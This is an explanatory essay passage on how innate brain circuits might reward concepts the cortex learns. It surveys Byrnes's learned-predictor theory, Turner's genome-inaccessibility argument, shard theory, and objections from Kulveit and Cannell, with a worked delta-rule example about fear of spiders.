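# How genome-specified circuits can reward concepts the cortex learns

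## The problem of innate motives for learned concepts

An innate motive is a desire or aversion that genes build into an animal, such as hunger or the avoidance of pain. Many of the things people care about most, including status, fairness and the good opinion of particular friends, also seem to draw on innate motives. But a newborn has no concept of a reputation or a promotion. People learn such concepts over years, and each brain stores them differently. Reward is an internal signal that makes the thoughts and actions leading to it more likely. The problem is how circuits specified by genes can attach reward to these learned concepts.

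The AI researcher and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever described the puzzle in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*, 2025). He said a desire for good-smelling food is easy to explain because smells are chemicals, the nose has sensors for them, and genes can specify a connection from those sensors to the neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward and learning. But no sensor detects whether a person is in good standing with others. A large part of the brain must piece together many scraps of information to work that out, and it is much harder to imagine genes connecting dopamine neurons to the result. Sutskever had considered and rejected the idea that genes tie reward to fixed locations in the brain, and said he was "unaware of a good hypothesis" for how evolution made this connection.

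Sutskever also found it puzzling that social desires are so reliable, appearing even in people with serious emotional problems, and that they evolved quickly. The claim about speed is weaker. Fei Chen and Evan Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, cite rodent experiments in which stimulating particular groups of cells produced thirst, itch, nausea and even a state resembling social isolation. If rodents have dedicated cells for something like loneliness, part of the machinery for social desires is probably far older than human society, and less may have had to evolve quickly than Sutskever supposed.

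The wish to feel liked or admired is puzzling if it is innate rather than learned from the other benefits approval brings. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, argues in *Symbol Grounding & Human Social Instincts* (2022, revised 2025) that it is innate. His evidence is mostly everyday observation. Young children crave admiration even when it gains them nothing else. Byrnes would be happier to learn that Tom Hanks secretly thought well of him than that an obscure bureaucrat with more power over his life did. The desire also appears to exist across cultures, and its strength varies from person to person, as sensitivity to pain does, down to near absence in some psychopaths. Praise might still have become pleasant in its own right because it so often accompanied food and comfort during infancy, but these observations make an innate motive plausible enough to need a mechanism.

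### The parts of the brain involved

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which starts life with almost no useful content and acquires it through experience, and a steering subsystem, which holds innate circuits. An innate circuit is a group of neurons whose wiring and responses are largely specified by genes. The steering subsystem produces some behaviour directly and sends the rewards and other signals that direct learning elsewhere.

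| Structure | What it does | Mainly learns or mainly prewired |
|---|---|---|
| Cortex | The folded outer layer of the brain; builds a model of the world, including people, words and plans | Learns |
| Striatum | Lies beneath the cortex; helps to forecast how rewarding a situation or plan will be | Learns |
| Amygdala | A small structure deep in each side of the brain; links situations to bodily reactions such as fear | Learns, in Byrnes's scheme |
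| Hypothalamus | A small region at the base of the brain; regulates hunger, thirst, temperature and reproduction, and drives some social behaviour | Prewired |
| Brainstem | Joins the brain to the spinal cord; runs breathing, swallowing and many reflexes, and contains many of the dopamine neurons | Prewired |
| Superior colliculus | A part of the brainstem with its own input from the eyes; detects simple visual patterns such as sudden movement | Prewired |

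The brain has two visual systems, one in the cortex and one in the superior colliculus. Adam Marblestone, a former Google DeepMind neuroscientist who has taken up Byrnes's ideas, explains in an essay for *Asterisk* that the superior colliculus gives the steering subsystem a view of the world that does not pass through the cortex. An animal can therefore react before its cortex has finished processing a scene, or has learned what a face looks like. This view is crude, and *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) compares what such circuits detect to simple arrangements of blobs and textures of motion, well short of what a modern image classifier can recognise. A circuit of this kind might respond to a spider scuttling across the floor, but it could not respond to a sarcastic remark.

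Atlases of the mouse brain provide physical evidence for the two-part division. Researchers measured which genes were active in millions of individual cells and used the results to sort neurons into thousands of types. They found the greatest variety in the hypothalamus, the brainstem and neighbouring deep regions. The cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum consist largely of the same few types repeated many times. Neuroscientists had expected great variety in the cortex, which supports higher thought, and one estimate put the number of cell types there as high as 1,000.

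Chen and Macosko attribute the pattern to what each region has to do. A region that learns can grow by adding copies of a general-purpose unit, because experience supplies the content, whereas a region that stores separate rules for swallowing, thirst and mating needs special hardware for each. Chen and Macosko compare the steering subsystem to the scoring rule of AlphaZero, a chess program that learns all of its strategy from a score of +1 for a win and –1 for a loss. An animal's scoring rule has to cover far more situations, which would account for the variety of cells. The atlases are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it, because counting cell types does not show what the cells compute.

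The boundary between the two subsystems is also less sharp than the table suggests. Chen and Macosko acknowledge that innate drives change in strength at puberty, with body fat and with social rank, so the steering subsystem is not rigid. Genes also specify the learning rules that the cortex follows. Byrnes claims that genes give the cortex a way of learning and that the concepts come from experience.

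### Three kinds of learning

Someone walking down a dark staircase who expects one more step than there is feels a jolt when their foot lands early, because the brain predicted a different sensation. The brain can learn by predicting its own input in this way without a teacher, since the next moment of experience supplies the correct answer. In a second interview, Patel's *Adam Marblestone* (2025), Marblestone described one version of the idea, in which every area of the cortex learns to predict any part of its input from any other part. He presented it as a possibility and said that nobody knows what the cortex is trained to do. Whatever the exact rule, it produces learned representations, which are patterns of neural activity that come to stand for something through experience.

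Learning from a teaching signal works differently, because the signal provides the output that neurons should have produced. A dental patient who has had a painful filling tenses at the whine of the drill on the next visit, before anything touches a tooth. On the first visit, the pain itself caused the tensing. That reaction served as the teaching signal for some neurons that could predict it from the sounds and sights just before it. They adjusted their connections to do so, and now the sound alone makes the patient tense. In Marblestone's example, innate circuits produce a flinch when something small and dark darts towards the body, and neurons in the amygdala learn to predict the flinch from whatever the cortex was representing up to a few seconds earlier.

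In learning from reward, the signal is a score. A toddler who receives a biscuit after saying "please" says it more often. The biscuit indicates only that the result was good, not what the child should have said, so the child has to discover useful behaviour by trying things out. A teaching signal carries more information because it gives the correct output for one particular forecast.

All three probably contribute to social life, but they don't obviously explain why an insult hurts. The cortex can learn the concept of an insult by predicting its input, just as it can learn the concept of a teapot, and this learning doesn't make the insult hurt. A teaching signal or a negative reward could make it hurt if an innate circuit sent the signal when an insult occurred. However, a circuit with access only to blobs, loud noises and touch has no obvious way to detect an insult.

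### Why a learned concept has no label

Suppose Ana hears from a friend that Marco finds her charming, and a week later hears that Piotr does too. She admires Marco and can barely stand Piotr. The two remarks sound almost the same. Her cortex builds both thoughts from the same kinds of data: memories of a face and a voice, knowledge of grammar, and a guess about what someone else is thinking. Yet the thought about Marco delights her, and the thought about Piotr makes her uneasy.

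To the hypothalamus, each thought is only a set of active cortical neurons, and nothing about those neurons marks one set as good news from an admired person. Byrnes calls the cortex's model of the world an unlabelled data structure, whose entries amount to something like "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184". The neurons that represent a particular concept also differ between people. A stranger has no neurons that represent Marco, and Marco's sister represents him with a different set than Ana does.

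The genome cannot specify which neurons to wire to the right circuit, because which neurons come to represent Marco depends on Ana's experiences. If learning finds the connection instead, the source of its training signal still has to be explained, since, as Byrnes points out, a learning process needs a signal that marks when its output was right or wrong.

Marblestone gave Patel the example of describing AI researcher Yann LeCun's theory badly on the podcast and then picturing LeCun's annoyance. Shame may be an ancient reaction, but our ancestors never encountered podcasts, AI theories or LeCun. The neurons that represent LeCun being upset with Marblestone must somehow activate the circuit for shame.

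Byrnes calls this a symbol grounding problem and restates it in the 2026 version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad used the term for the question of how symbols inside a thinking system connect to things in the world. Byrnes applies it to a connection inside the brain. Even if Ana's concept of Marco correctly refers to the real Marco, her hypothalamus would still need a way to detect what sort of thought it is receiving.

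The severity of the problem depends on how much the cortex learns from scratch. Byrnes concedes that a critic could treat the puzzle as a reason to reject the premise that the cortex learns from scratch. If genes placed even a few social categories at predictable points in the cortex, innate circuits could connect to them. The circuits would still need a route from a general category such as "person" to the thought that Marco, in particular, approves.

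### What a solution must explain

A theory has to explain how a motive attaches to the right concept. A general sensitivity to other people is not enough, because similar thoughts call for opposite reactions. For example, the news that someone is happy can please a friend and upset a rival. The mechanism must also work for people with very different experiences. Patel doubted that people born blind lack the wish to be liked, even though sighted people rely heavily on faces to tell whether others approve of them. A mechanism that depended entirely on seeing smiles would therefore be a poor candidate.

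The motive must then stay attached to the concept as the concept changes. Parents still love their child at twenty, though the child looks and sounds very different from the newborn. The brain's representation of the concept may also change as further learning reorganises the cortex. A reader raised this difficulty in a comment on Byrnes's account of imprinting, the process by which a gosling fixes on a mother soon after hatching. The reader argued that if the gosling's brain learned to recognise its mother in one short period and then stopped updating what it had learned, recognition should decay as the surrounding representations changed.

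Byrnes thought the drift might be harmless but had no firm remedy if it was not. He raised one possible rule, in which the brain updates to full confidence once it is more than 95% confident that it is seeing the mother. This might keep recognition up to date, but it might also reinforce its own mistakes until the gosling responded to meaningless patterns, because the brain has no independent check on its answer once the innate signal has stopped.

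A theory should also explain why motives sometimes attach to the wrong thing. Goslings imprint on a conspicuous object they see roughly 13 to 16 hours after hatching. In nature that object is almost always the mother, but goslings without her have imprinted on boots and boxes. The genes therefore specify something much looser than "mother goose". Such errors indicate which cues the innate circuit uses and when.

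Innate motives can also fail because the environment has changed. Caribou time their migration by day length, while the plants they eat grow according to temperature. As the climate has warmed, the two schedules have diverged, so the cue the caribou still follow no longer predicts food. Chen and Macosko see a similar mismatch in people, whose drive for social approval evolved long before social media existed. An account of human motives should be able to distinguish a drive that has attached to the wrong object, like the gosling's, from one whose usual object is no longer useful.

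### The main proposed answers

There are four main answers, and they can be combined. The simplest is that genes reward only basic things such as food, warmth and gentle touch, and that approval or friendship becomes valuable because it reliably leads to them. Byrnes and Marblestone think that crude innate detectors, such as those for faces and voices, train learned predictors that then respond to far more abstract thoughts. A third answer is that natural selection produced specialised mental mechanisms, or evolved modules, each shaped for a particular social problem such as spotting cheats or recognising kin. The fourth, cultural answer is that people acquire much of what they care about, and even some of the mental machinery for caring about it, from the community that raises them.

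## The argument that the genome cannot reach learned concepts

Most adults fear death, resent being cheated and notice who outranks them. In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher then at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that evolution is very unlikely to have built a circuit for each of these reactions. Starting from the symbol grounding problem, Turner reached a more radical conclusion than Byrnes, who asks how innate social motives find their targets. Turner inferred that genes do not directly specify most such motives.

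### The argument in steps

Turner's main example is the fear of death.

1. People learn the concept of death, probably in a cortex whose fine wiring is random at birth. Like Ana's concept of Marco, it therefore ends up in different neurons in different people. Even the broad area that processes language varies.
2. A fixed circuit can respond only to neurons whose location, or "neural address", is predictable.
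3. The concept of death has no predictable address, so genes cannot specify a circuit that fires when a person thinks about death and stays silent otherwise.

A programmer who wants an AI to value trees faces the same difficulty if they have to write the code that finds its concept of a tree before training begins. Turner adds that the argument could hold even if the cortex isn't wired randomly, since genes might give it a good deal of structure without determining where it will store the concept of death.

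By the same reasoning, Turner inferred that genes cannot specify circuits that detect when a person is:

- thinking about seeking power
- thinking about cheating on a partner
- facing a sunk cost, meaning money or effort that is already gone
- being scammed, as far as the person can tell, so that the circuit could trigger a wish to punish
- weighing probabilities, so that the circuit could produce the framing effect, in which the wording of a choice changes the decision
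- thinking about family
- thinking about goals, so that the circuit could make the person confuse ends with means
- revising a basic picture of the world, for example on learning that animals consist of cells
- thinking about tampering with their own reward signals
- thinking about something real, as opposed to something fictional or simulated
- dealing with someone they consider higher in status

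The list includes both motives and errors of reasoning, and the errors are weaker examples. A commenter on the essay doubted that the framing effect needs a detector, because any brain with limited computing power has to take shortcuts. Turner replied that limited computing power is compatible with a huge range of biases and doesn't explain why people have these particular ones. Still, many people have proposed an innate detector for cheats, but few would have proposed one for probabilities.

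Raw sensory input is an exception because the cells that carry signals out of the retina are in a predictable place. Genes could connect these cells to a crude detector for cute faces, and connect the detector to reward. Turner thought that genes specify circuits of this kind, along with the brain's learning rules and large-scale layout, and that more abstract values develop from there.

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist who wrote *The heritability of human values* (2022), objected that the same reasoning would rule out the evolution of hearts and retinas, which genes build without any access to the finished organ. Quintin Pope, who developed these ideas with Turner, replied that the argument concerns only how a fixed circuit can interact with a learned model of the world. The reply seems right, because a heart develops in the same part of the chest in everyone, so genes can run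 a nerve to it, while the neurons that will represent a particular swindle have no standard position.

### The three options and Turner's odds

The essay closes with three possibilities, at least one of which must be true. The first is that engineers can overcome the problem of locating learned concepts in AI systems, and the genome has already overcome it in brains. The second is that the genome has a solution that engineers cannot copy. The third, which Turner believed, is that the genome cannot directly address the vast majority of the thoughts and concepts that interest us.

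Turner's original essay gave less than a 4% chance that evolution had found a way to build a circuit that checks whether a person is thinking about other people. After a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Turner put the chance that genes access several interesting mental events at about 8%. Turner lowered that estimate to 3% at the end of August 2022, partly because of a 1950s dispute about animal instinct. Konrad Lorenz had treated a chick's pecking as inborn, and Daniel Lehrman answered with research that traced it to movements the chick makes inside the egg. Lehrman's argument is a good reason to distrust the word "innate", but it has little bearing on whether an innate circuit can come to respond to a learned concept.

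In October 2024 Turner raised the estimate to 30% because of gradient routing, a technique for training artificial networks. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024), which Turner co-authored, had introduced the technique. Training changes the connections in a network a little after each example. Gradient routing confines the changes caused by chosen examples to a chosen region, so what the network learns from them ends up there. If genes could steer what an infant learns about people into one patch of cortex, the concept of a person would have a roughly predictable location, which would cast doubt on the third step of the argument.

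Turner called this possible but did not claim that brains do it. The technique also needs something to sort the examples. Researchers can label them for an artificial network, but an infant would need an innate detector that sorts them by sights, sounds and other sensations. Such routing could plausibly gather knowledge about faces in one place, but it is harder to see how it would separate fair bargains from unfair ones.

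### Shard theory

If genes cannot attach reward to the thought of a friend, friendship must become valuable in some other way. Pope and Turner proposed one in September 2022 and called it shard theory. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from Turner's research centre at Berkeley, describes a shard as an influence on decisions that past rewards have formed and that becomes active in certain contexts. The theory assumes that the cortex starts with random local wiring and learns by prediction and from crude innate rewards.

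A child's liking for juice is a simple example. A one-year-old tips a cup and tastes something sweet. Taste nerves follow a fixed route, so genes can specify a circuit that makes sweetness rewarding. The reward strengthens what the child's brain was doing a moment earlier, including seeing the cup, reaching for it and lifting it. The next time the child sees a cup, they are more likely to reach for it. At first this is only a habit that has no effect when the cup is out of sight.

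Meanwhile the child's cortex learns that juice comes from the fridge, that adults can open the fridge, and that pointing gets an adult's attention. When thoughts about these facts lead to juice, reward strengthens those thoughts too. By age three the child can think of juice in an empty bedroom, walk to the kitchen and ask for some. The child now wants juice and plans how to get it, although no gene refers to juice, fridges or parents.

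CHAI's summary applies the same reasoning to friendship. A friend's smile produces reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led up to it, such as a decision to visit the friend or tell a joke. Over time these thoughts become a lasting tendency to seek the friend out. However, this example assumes that a smile is rewarding, whereas the juice example starts from a taste, for which an innate reward is uncontroversial. For a smile to be rewarding, there must be either an innate detector for smiles, which Turner's exception would allow, or earlier experience of smiles coming with food and comfort.

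Some of the reactions on Turner's list, such as the fear of death, may need no dedicated reward. People who enjoy their work and love their children have reasons to avoid death as soon as they understand that it would end both. Children often have to learn that death is more than a long sleep, which fits this explanation better than it fits an inborn fear that is triggered once they learn the concept.

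Pope also argued that values survive changes in a person's beliefs because people keep their old concepts when they learn new ones. A biology student who learns that dogs consist of cells still thinks of the animal at the door as a dog, and the student's affection for it remains attached to that everyday concept. This explains why new concepts need not disturb old values, but not how a value survives drift in the neurons that represent the old concept.

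Shard theory is less convincing on why people's values are so similar. It holds that values depend on personal history, so it has to explain why people with very different childhoods nearly all dislike humiliation. Pope and Turner can say that similar rewards in similar surroundings produce similar values, and they do not deny that genes matter. Pope roughly guessed that genetic differences account for about half of the variation in a typical trait, including values. But an explanation based on similar rewards depends on what the innate rewards are, and "crude" describes them only vaguely. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, Byrnes estimated that a full description of the human reward function would take thousands of lines of pseudocode, an informal outline of a computer program. That is tiny compared with everything an adult has learned, but it is enough to specify a great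 many social rewards.

Another criticism concerns how values spread. ErisApprentice (2024), in *Shard Theory*, compared the theory with research on learning and found that it fits conditioning, in which an animal learns to associate a cue with a result. The theory explains less about how general beliefs change particular likes and dislikes. Someone who reads about child labour on cocoa farms may lose the taste for chocolate without having had a bad experience with it. A history of rewards for eating chocolate does not predict that change, though a history of rewards for being kind might.

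### Kulveit's objection: older circuits and the state of the body

Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group on systems made up of humans and AIs, thinks Turner's essay has the wrong starting point. Animals were finding food, avoiding danger and reproducing long before they had a cortex, so the genome already specified circuits that set goals and regulated the body to meet them. When the cortex evolved, it needed only a connection to these circuits, not a new set of goals. In a later review of the essay, Kulveit wrote that interoception, the sensing of the body's own state, provides this connection.

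Kulveit's explanation relies on predictive processing, a theory that prediction is central to everything the brain does, including how it handles signals from the body. Suppose a man with a knife steps out of a doorway. The cortex recognises the danger, older circuits release stress hormones and speed up the heart, and the cortex then receives signals of these changes. Because it learns to predict them, its concept of an armed stranger becomes linked to the bodily state of fear. Later, just imagining the man produces some of that state. On this view, the cortex builds its concept of danger partly to predict what the older circuits will do, so the genome doesn't need to contain instructions for finding that concept.

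Goals enter through predictions that learning cannot revise. Kulveit had described these in the discussion of an earlier essay, *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*. One such prediction is "not being hungry". When an animal is hungry, this prediction is false, and the animal makes it true by eating. Everything it learns about finding and getting food develops around that fixed prediction.

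Turner agreed that the essay should have discussed the older circuits. Turner also expected some of what Kulveit described to be happening, but asked what evidence shows that it gives genes access to abstract concepts. The knife example does not settle this, because it shows only that a thought can trigger fear in an adult, which Turner never denied, and not how the thought came to do so. The kind of learning that makes a dental patient tense at the drill could be enough to explain the reaction to a knife. There still needs to be an explanation of what first made the body react to an unfair division of an inheritance.

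Interoception also falls within Turner's exception. Signals about heart rate, temperature and hunger reach the brain along fixed routes, just as signals from the eye do. Kulveit's proposal is therefore compatible with the claim that genes need a predictable address, and it adds a large group of signals that have one. These signals may be more useful than raw sights and sounds, because a racing heart already reflects a good deal of processing of the situation.

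### Cannell's objection: a crude cue at the right time

Jacob Cannell, an entrepreneur who writes about AI and neuroscience, thinks evolution solved the problem and had to solve it repeatedly. Cannell's *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022) calls the solution correlation-guided proxy matching. The proxy is a simple innate circuit that responds to roughly the same things as a concept the cortex will later learn.

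Suppose an innate circuit responds to upright shapes with a head and limbs. During infancy, some neurons in the cortex also begin to respond to people. The two groups tend to be active at the same time, and this correlation allows the innate circuit to locate the cortical neurons and connect to them. As the cortical neurons keep learning, they come to recognise a person who is sitting down or half hidden behind a door, and the innate circuit benefits from each improvement without any change to its design.

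The proxy only has to distinguish an early, rough concept of a person from whatever else the infant's cortex has learned by then. It could not pick out an adult's concept of a person from the millions of other things an adult knows, so the connection must form during a critical period. The connection can go wrong if the infant's surroundings are unusual, and Cannell cites imprinting on the wrong object as the kind of failure to expect.

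A crude cue can also be a poor training signal, as Cannell acknowledged in an exchange with Byrnes. Suppose a program is trained to recognise cats from pictures, only a fifth of which contain one, and a bad cat detector supplies the labels. If the program merely copied the labels, it would copy the detector's mistakes. Cannell suggested that the cortex could do better because it already has a model of what kinds of things exist. It could learn to respond to things that trigger the detector and also closely resemble the real cats it saw during training. It might then reject a stuffed toy that triggers the detector.

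Byrnes judged the proposal "very much on the right track", but Turner was not persuaded that it shows genes reliably locating learned concepts. Cannell answered that "reliably" was too strict a requirement, since the method works only when early life is reasonably normal. When another commenter appealed to proxies, Turner replied that the familiar cases, such as imprinting, all depend on things an animal can see, hear or smell. The genome can already reach such sensory cues, so these cases do not show that it can reach learned concepts. Turner then asked what proxy could pick out the thought "someone is cheating me" well enough to explain why people care so consistently about punishing cheats. The candidates Turner could think of, such as a detector for the bodily signs of anger, seemed implausible.

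Cannell had a partial answer. He grouped anger with jealousy, vengeance and the sense of justice as variations on one mechanism for punishing people who do harm. He argued that a crude cue triggers this mechanism, since people get angry even at inanimate objects. A man who kicks a vending machine for keeping his money knows that it has not wronged him, so something simpler than the idea of a wrong probably set off his anger. But Cannell did not say what the cue is. If it is something like the sudden loss of an expected reward, bad weather would also set off the anger, and we would still need to explain how frustration becomes a sense of injustice.

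Cannell also argues that fewer cases need a proxy. He thinks children have a general drive to gain control over their surroundings, which he calls empowerment, and that they seek status because other people's opinions affect what they can do. Byrnes strongly disagrees and thinks a drive for status is innate. If Cannell is right, Turner's challenge applies to fewer items on the list.

### Picking out a concept by examples

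Another objection is that a few examples can single out a concept wherever the brain stores it. A commenter on Turner's essay imagined a genome that stored a handful of pictures of trees. Once the brain had matured, the genome could test which neuron responded most strongly to all of them and connect that neuron to reward. The commenter did not think that this literally happens, but used it to illustrate the principle. Death could similarly be identified as what follows severe illness, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves other creatures unable to act.

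Turner thought that these clues were also abstract and would pose the same difficulty. A genome can specify a circuit that detects a patch of colour in signals from the eye, but "unable to act" is as hard to locate in the cortex as "dead". Another participant added that ideas of death differ too much between cultures for a fixed set of examples to work. The commenter replied that the examples would need to capture only what mattered for survival, such as the fact that a dead lion stops biting, which people who believe in ghosts also expect.

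Turner and the commenter disagreed less than it first seemed. The commenter expected genes to single out only a few concepts in this way and thought that most values emerge from their interaction. Turner accepted that such a mechanism was possible in principle and gave a 4–8% chance that methods of this kind explain a significant part of human mental life.

### How much depends on "directly"

Turner's argument rules out one kind of mechanism, a prewired connection from an innate circuit to the particular neurons that represent a swindle. Turner also rejected the idea that the relative positions of concepts might be predictable enough for the genome to locate them, citing the reorganised brains of people born blind. The argument is strongest for abstract concepts that have no typical look, sound or feel.

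Turner's use of "directly" excludes anything that genes bring about through learning, however dependably, so the argument does not show that genes have little effect on how people respond to being swindled. For example, nearly everyone's visual cortex develops neurons that respond to edges, but Turner counts these as learned because they form when a learning process supplied by genes is exposed to edges. Ngo complained that someone else might call a method direct that Turner considered roundabout. On Ngo's broader usage, if a process leads almost every child to resent cheats, the genome would count as specifying that resentment through it.

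Another commenter thought "directly specified" was too poorly defined to argue about and suggested a measurement instead. The commenter treated the brain as a function of two inputs, the genome *g* and the environment *e*, and used *h*(*g*, *e*) for some feature of the resulting brain, such as how strongly a person resents cheats. A clear measure of genetic influence would then be how much *h* varies when *g* changes, compared with when *e* changes. But Pope and Turner wanted to know what mechanism produces the influence, and two very different mechanisms could produce the same measurements.

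The remaining disagreement is about what a crude detector does when it fires. In shard theory, a detector for smiles produces reward, and the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile. The detector need never respond to anything but smiles. In Cannell's account, the detector's activity helps an innate circuit find the cortex's concept of a pleased person, and afterwards the concept alone can activate the circuit. A commenter who separated these possibilities expected both to be true. Their predictions differ when someone reads a letter of praise in an empty room. Shard theory can explain why the reader values the letter, since similar words have led to good things before. If Cannell is right, the letter should also produce the innate reaction that a smile once produced.

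## Innate detectors that train learned predictors

Byrnes, like Cannell, starts from crude innate cues, but in his account the training usually continues for life. His account centers on learned predictors, groups of neurons that learn to forecast an innate signal from whatever the cortex currently represents. The latest version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, a May 2026 preprint, uses these predictors to explain how innate circuits could respond to thoughts about other people. Fear of spiders is a simpler example of the mechanism because it involves no social concepts.

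### From a skittering shape to a spoken warning

A person sees a large spider run across a basement floor. The superior colliculus, or perhaps a small structure next to it, detects a pattern of shape and movement, and innate circuits make the person flinch and their heart speed up. The detector is crude, so a centipede can set it off, and it can miss an odd-looking spider that sits still.

The reaction also serves as a teaching signal for a predictor, which Byrnes places in the amygdala or in parts of the striatum. The predictor receives input from many cortical neurons, some representing the spider and others the basement, the smell of damp or the box the person came to fetch. It strengthens its connections from the neurons that were active just before the reaction. Over several encounters, the spider neurons are the ones reliably active before the reaction. In the *Asterisk* essay, Marblestone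 describes this as a selection among inputs, in which those that improve the forecast stay connected and the rest weaken.

After training, the predictor's output can trigger the reaction by itself. If a friend says "there is a spider on your back", the superior colliculus detects no spider, but understanding the sentence activates the concept of a spider in the listener's cortex. The predictor responds to that activity and makes the listener flinch.

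Patel asked Marblestone how this could happen when the predictor had no training on that sentence. Marblestone answered that the detector receives only simple visual patterns, while the predictor receives the cortex's concepts. The concept of a spider becomes active whether someone sees a spider, hears the word or reads a book about spiders. The cortex has already learned that the word and the animal belong together, so the predictor needs to learn only one connection.

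This arrangement avoids Turner's requirement for a predictable address. Genes specify roughly where the predictor is, which innate signal trains it and where its output goes, but they do not have to specify which cortical neurons will represent spiders. Only the predictor's input connections depend on experience. As *Symbol Grounding & Human Social Instincts* points out, the predictor's output travels along a genetically specified line to the steering subsystem, so an innate circuit can use it.

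Innate detectors remain useful after the predictor has learned. In *The “Short-Term Predictor”* (2022, revised 2026), Byrnes compares the two using flinching before a blow to the face. An innate detector for rapidly growing shapes works from birth, so an infant doesn't have to get hit to learn. A predictor needs experience, but it can use cues that none of the person's ancestors encountered, such as a golfer's shout of "Fore!" or the low ceiling of a particular room.

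### The update rule

Byrnes does not commit to a formula, and he expects real predictors to be more elaborate than any simple one. Some neurons in the cerebellum, for instance, appear to store an adjustable time delay. But a standard rule from machine learning, the delta rule, reproduces the basic behaviour:

change in weight = learning rate × (signal − prediction) × feature

A weight is the strength of the connection from one input to the predictor. The feature is that input's activity, here 1 if it is active and 0 if it is silent. The signal is 1 if the innate reaction occurs and 0 if it does not. The prediction is the sum of the weights of the active inputs. The learning rate determines how much a single experience can change a weight.

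Suppose the learning rate is 0.2 and every weight starts at zero.

| Event | Prediction | Signal | Signal − prediction | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider in the basement | 0 | 1 | 1 | spider 0.2, basement 0.2 |
| Spider in the garden | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | spider 0.36, basement 0.2, garden 0.16 |
| Basement, no spider | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | spider 0.36, basement 0.16, garden 0.16 |

The first spider leaves "spider" and "basement" with equal weights, because that one event doesn't show which of them mattered. The second spider adds 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 to "spider" and leaves "basement" unchanged, because the basement was not in mind and so its feature was 0. The basement visit without a spider then subtracts 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 from "basement". If every later spider turns up somewhere new, the weight of "spider" after *n* encounters is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 0.67 after five and 0.89 after ten.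 Five visits without a spider would reduce "basement" to about 0.07.

The rule also makes learning depend on surprise. After ten spiders, the predictor forecasts 0.89 of the reaction, so an eleventh changes the weights very little.

### How a forecast triggers the reaction

In *The “Long-Term Predictor”, and TD Learning* (2022, revised 2024), Byrnes describes the innate circuit as a switch with two modes. In "defer-to-predictor" mode, the circuit has no strong evidence of its own, and the predictor's output produces the reaction. In "override" mode, the circuit has direct evidence, such as a skittering shape, and sets the reaction regardless of the predictor's output.

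The first setting creates a loop. If the forecast produces the reaction and the reaction is the teaching signal, the forecast always proves correct. Someone who dreads the basement would feel dread there, so the signal would equal the prediction and no weight would change. Overrides break the loop by supplying a signal that the predictor did not produce.

Byrnes's example is a story from the therapist David Burns, who was afraid of heights as a schoolboy but wanted to join the stage crew of a play. A drama teacher told him to stand at the top of a 12-foot ladder and wait. After about 15 terrifying minutes, his fear suddenly disappeared, and he went on to love working near the ceiling. Byrnes suggests that the predictor kept forecasting danger until, after many minutes in which nothing happened, an innate circuit forced Burns's heart rate and stress hormones back to normal. This made the forecast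 wrong, so the predictor changed. Byrnes believes this explanation but acknowledges that it is speculation built on speculation. The story shows that fear can end abruptly without harm or rescue, but not that an innate circuit ended it.

The last row of the table therefore depends on something lowering the reaction. An override would lower it, and leaving the basement might be enough too, because when a situation changes, the new forecast serves as the teaching signal for the previous one. If the person climbs back to the kitchen and the forecast drops to zero, the predictor learns that its previous forecast was too high.

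The same arrangement can produce motives as well as reflexes. One predictor forecasts how good or bad a situation is overall. Suppose someone downstairs is cold and thinks of a warm sweater in the bedroom. The innate reward comes only when the sweater is on, but the thought of getting it has preceded warmth before, so the predictor gives that thought a positive value. This keeps the person walking for the thirty seconds it takes to get upstairs. Because the thought stays in mind throughout, the predictor can connect it to the reward in one step, without having to learn the value of each stair.

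Other predictors forecast specific reactions, such as goosebumps, crying or running away. According to Marblestone's *Asterisk* essay, Byrnes thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of these predictors. A single thought could then produce many bodily reactions along with a reward or penalty. Shard theory explains why a person returns to thoughts that have led to reward, and Byrnes's theory also explains why a thought can make someone blush.

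### Forced attention and the learning rate

A predictor that learns from whatever the cortex represents will learn the wrong association if the person is thinking about something else. In an earlier version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes imagined daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider appears at the edge of his vision. His superior colliculus detects the spider before he consciously notices it. If the predictor updated then, the thought of Swift would gain a weight of 0.2 and "spider" would gain nothing.

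To solve this, Byrnes proposes that the detector also triggers an orienting reflex. The eyes and head turn towards the movement, and attention involuntarily shifts to what the eyes are seeing. During a daydream, the higher visual areas of the cortex can represent a concert while the eyes point at a wall. Once attention moves to vision, those areas have to represent something that fits the incoming image. The daydream stops, the concept of a spider becomes active, and the predictor updates on that concept.

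Forced attention therefore also solves a timing problem. When a spider surprises someone, the concept of a spider isn't active in their cortex before the detector fires. Forced attention activates it while the reaction is still under way.

Attention alone cannot solve the problem, because people spend much of their time thinking about things that are not in front of them. In the May 2026 version, Byrnes replaced the daydream with the example of someone reading a novel whose hero is in a rage. The reader's cortex represents intense rage, but their body may show only mild anger, or none. If a predictor of anger kept learning during the chapter, the pairing of the concept of rage with a calm body would weaken a correct connection. Byrnes proposes that innate circuits set this predictor's learning rate to zero unless the reader is attending to their own bodily sensations. The predictor still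 produces forecasts while the person reads, but it does not learn. Byrnes later draws on this separation between using a predictor and training it to explain how an innate circuit could register another person's feelings.

In the notes to the new version, Byrnes wrote that he had described the daydream example poorly and partly incorrectly. He still thinks the problem is real and that the brain solves it in roughly this way. When something attracts attention, certain cells that release the chemical messenger acetylcholine pause their firing. This pause is well documented, and Byrnes suspects it is part of the solution. For the learning rate, he lists several possibilities, such as an error signal that innate circuits hold at zero or a separate chemical signal, and says he does not know which is right.

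### Why fear does not spread to everything nearby

Byrnes published and replied to an objection that arises because attention is not perfectly selective. If the predictor learns from whatever the cortex represents when a spider appears, the person should come to fear the spider, the corner it came from, the friend beside them and the fabric of their shirt.
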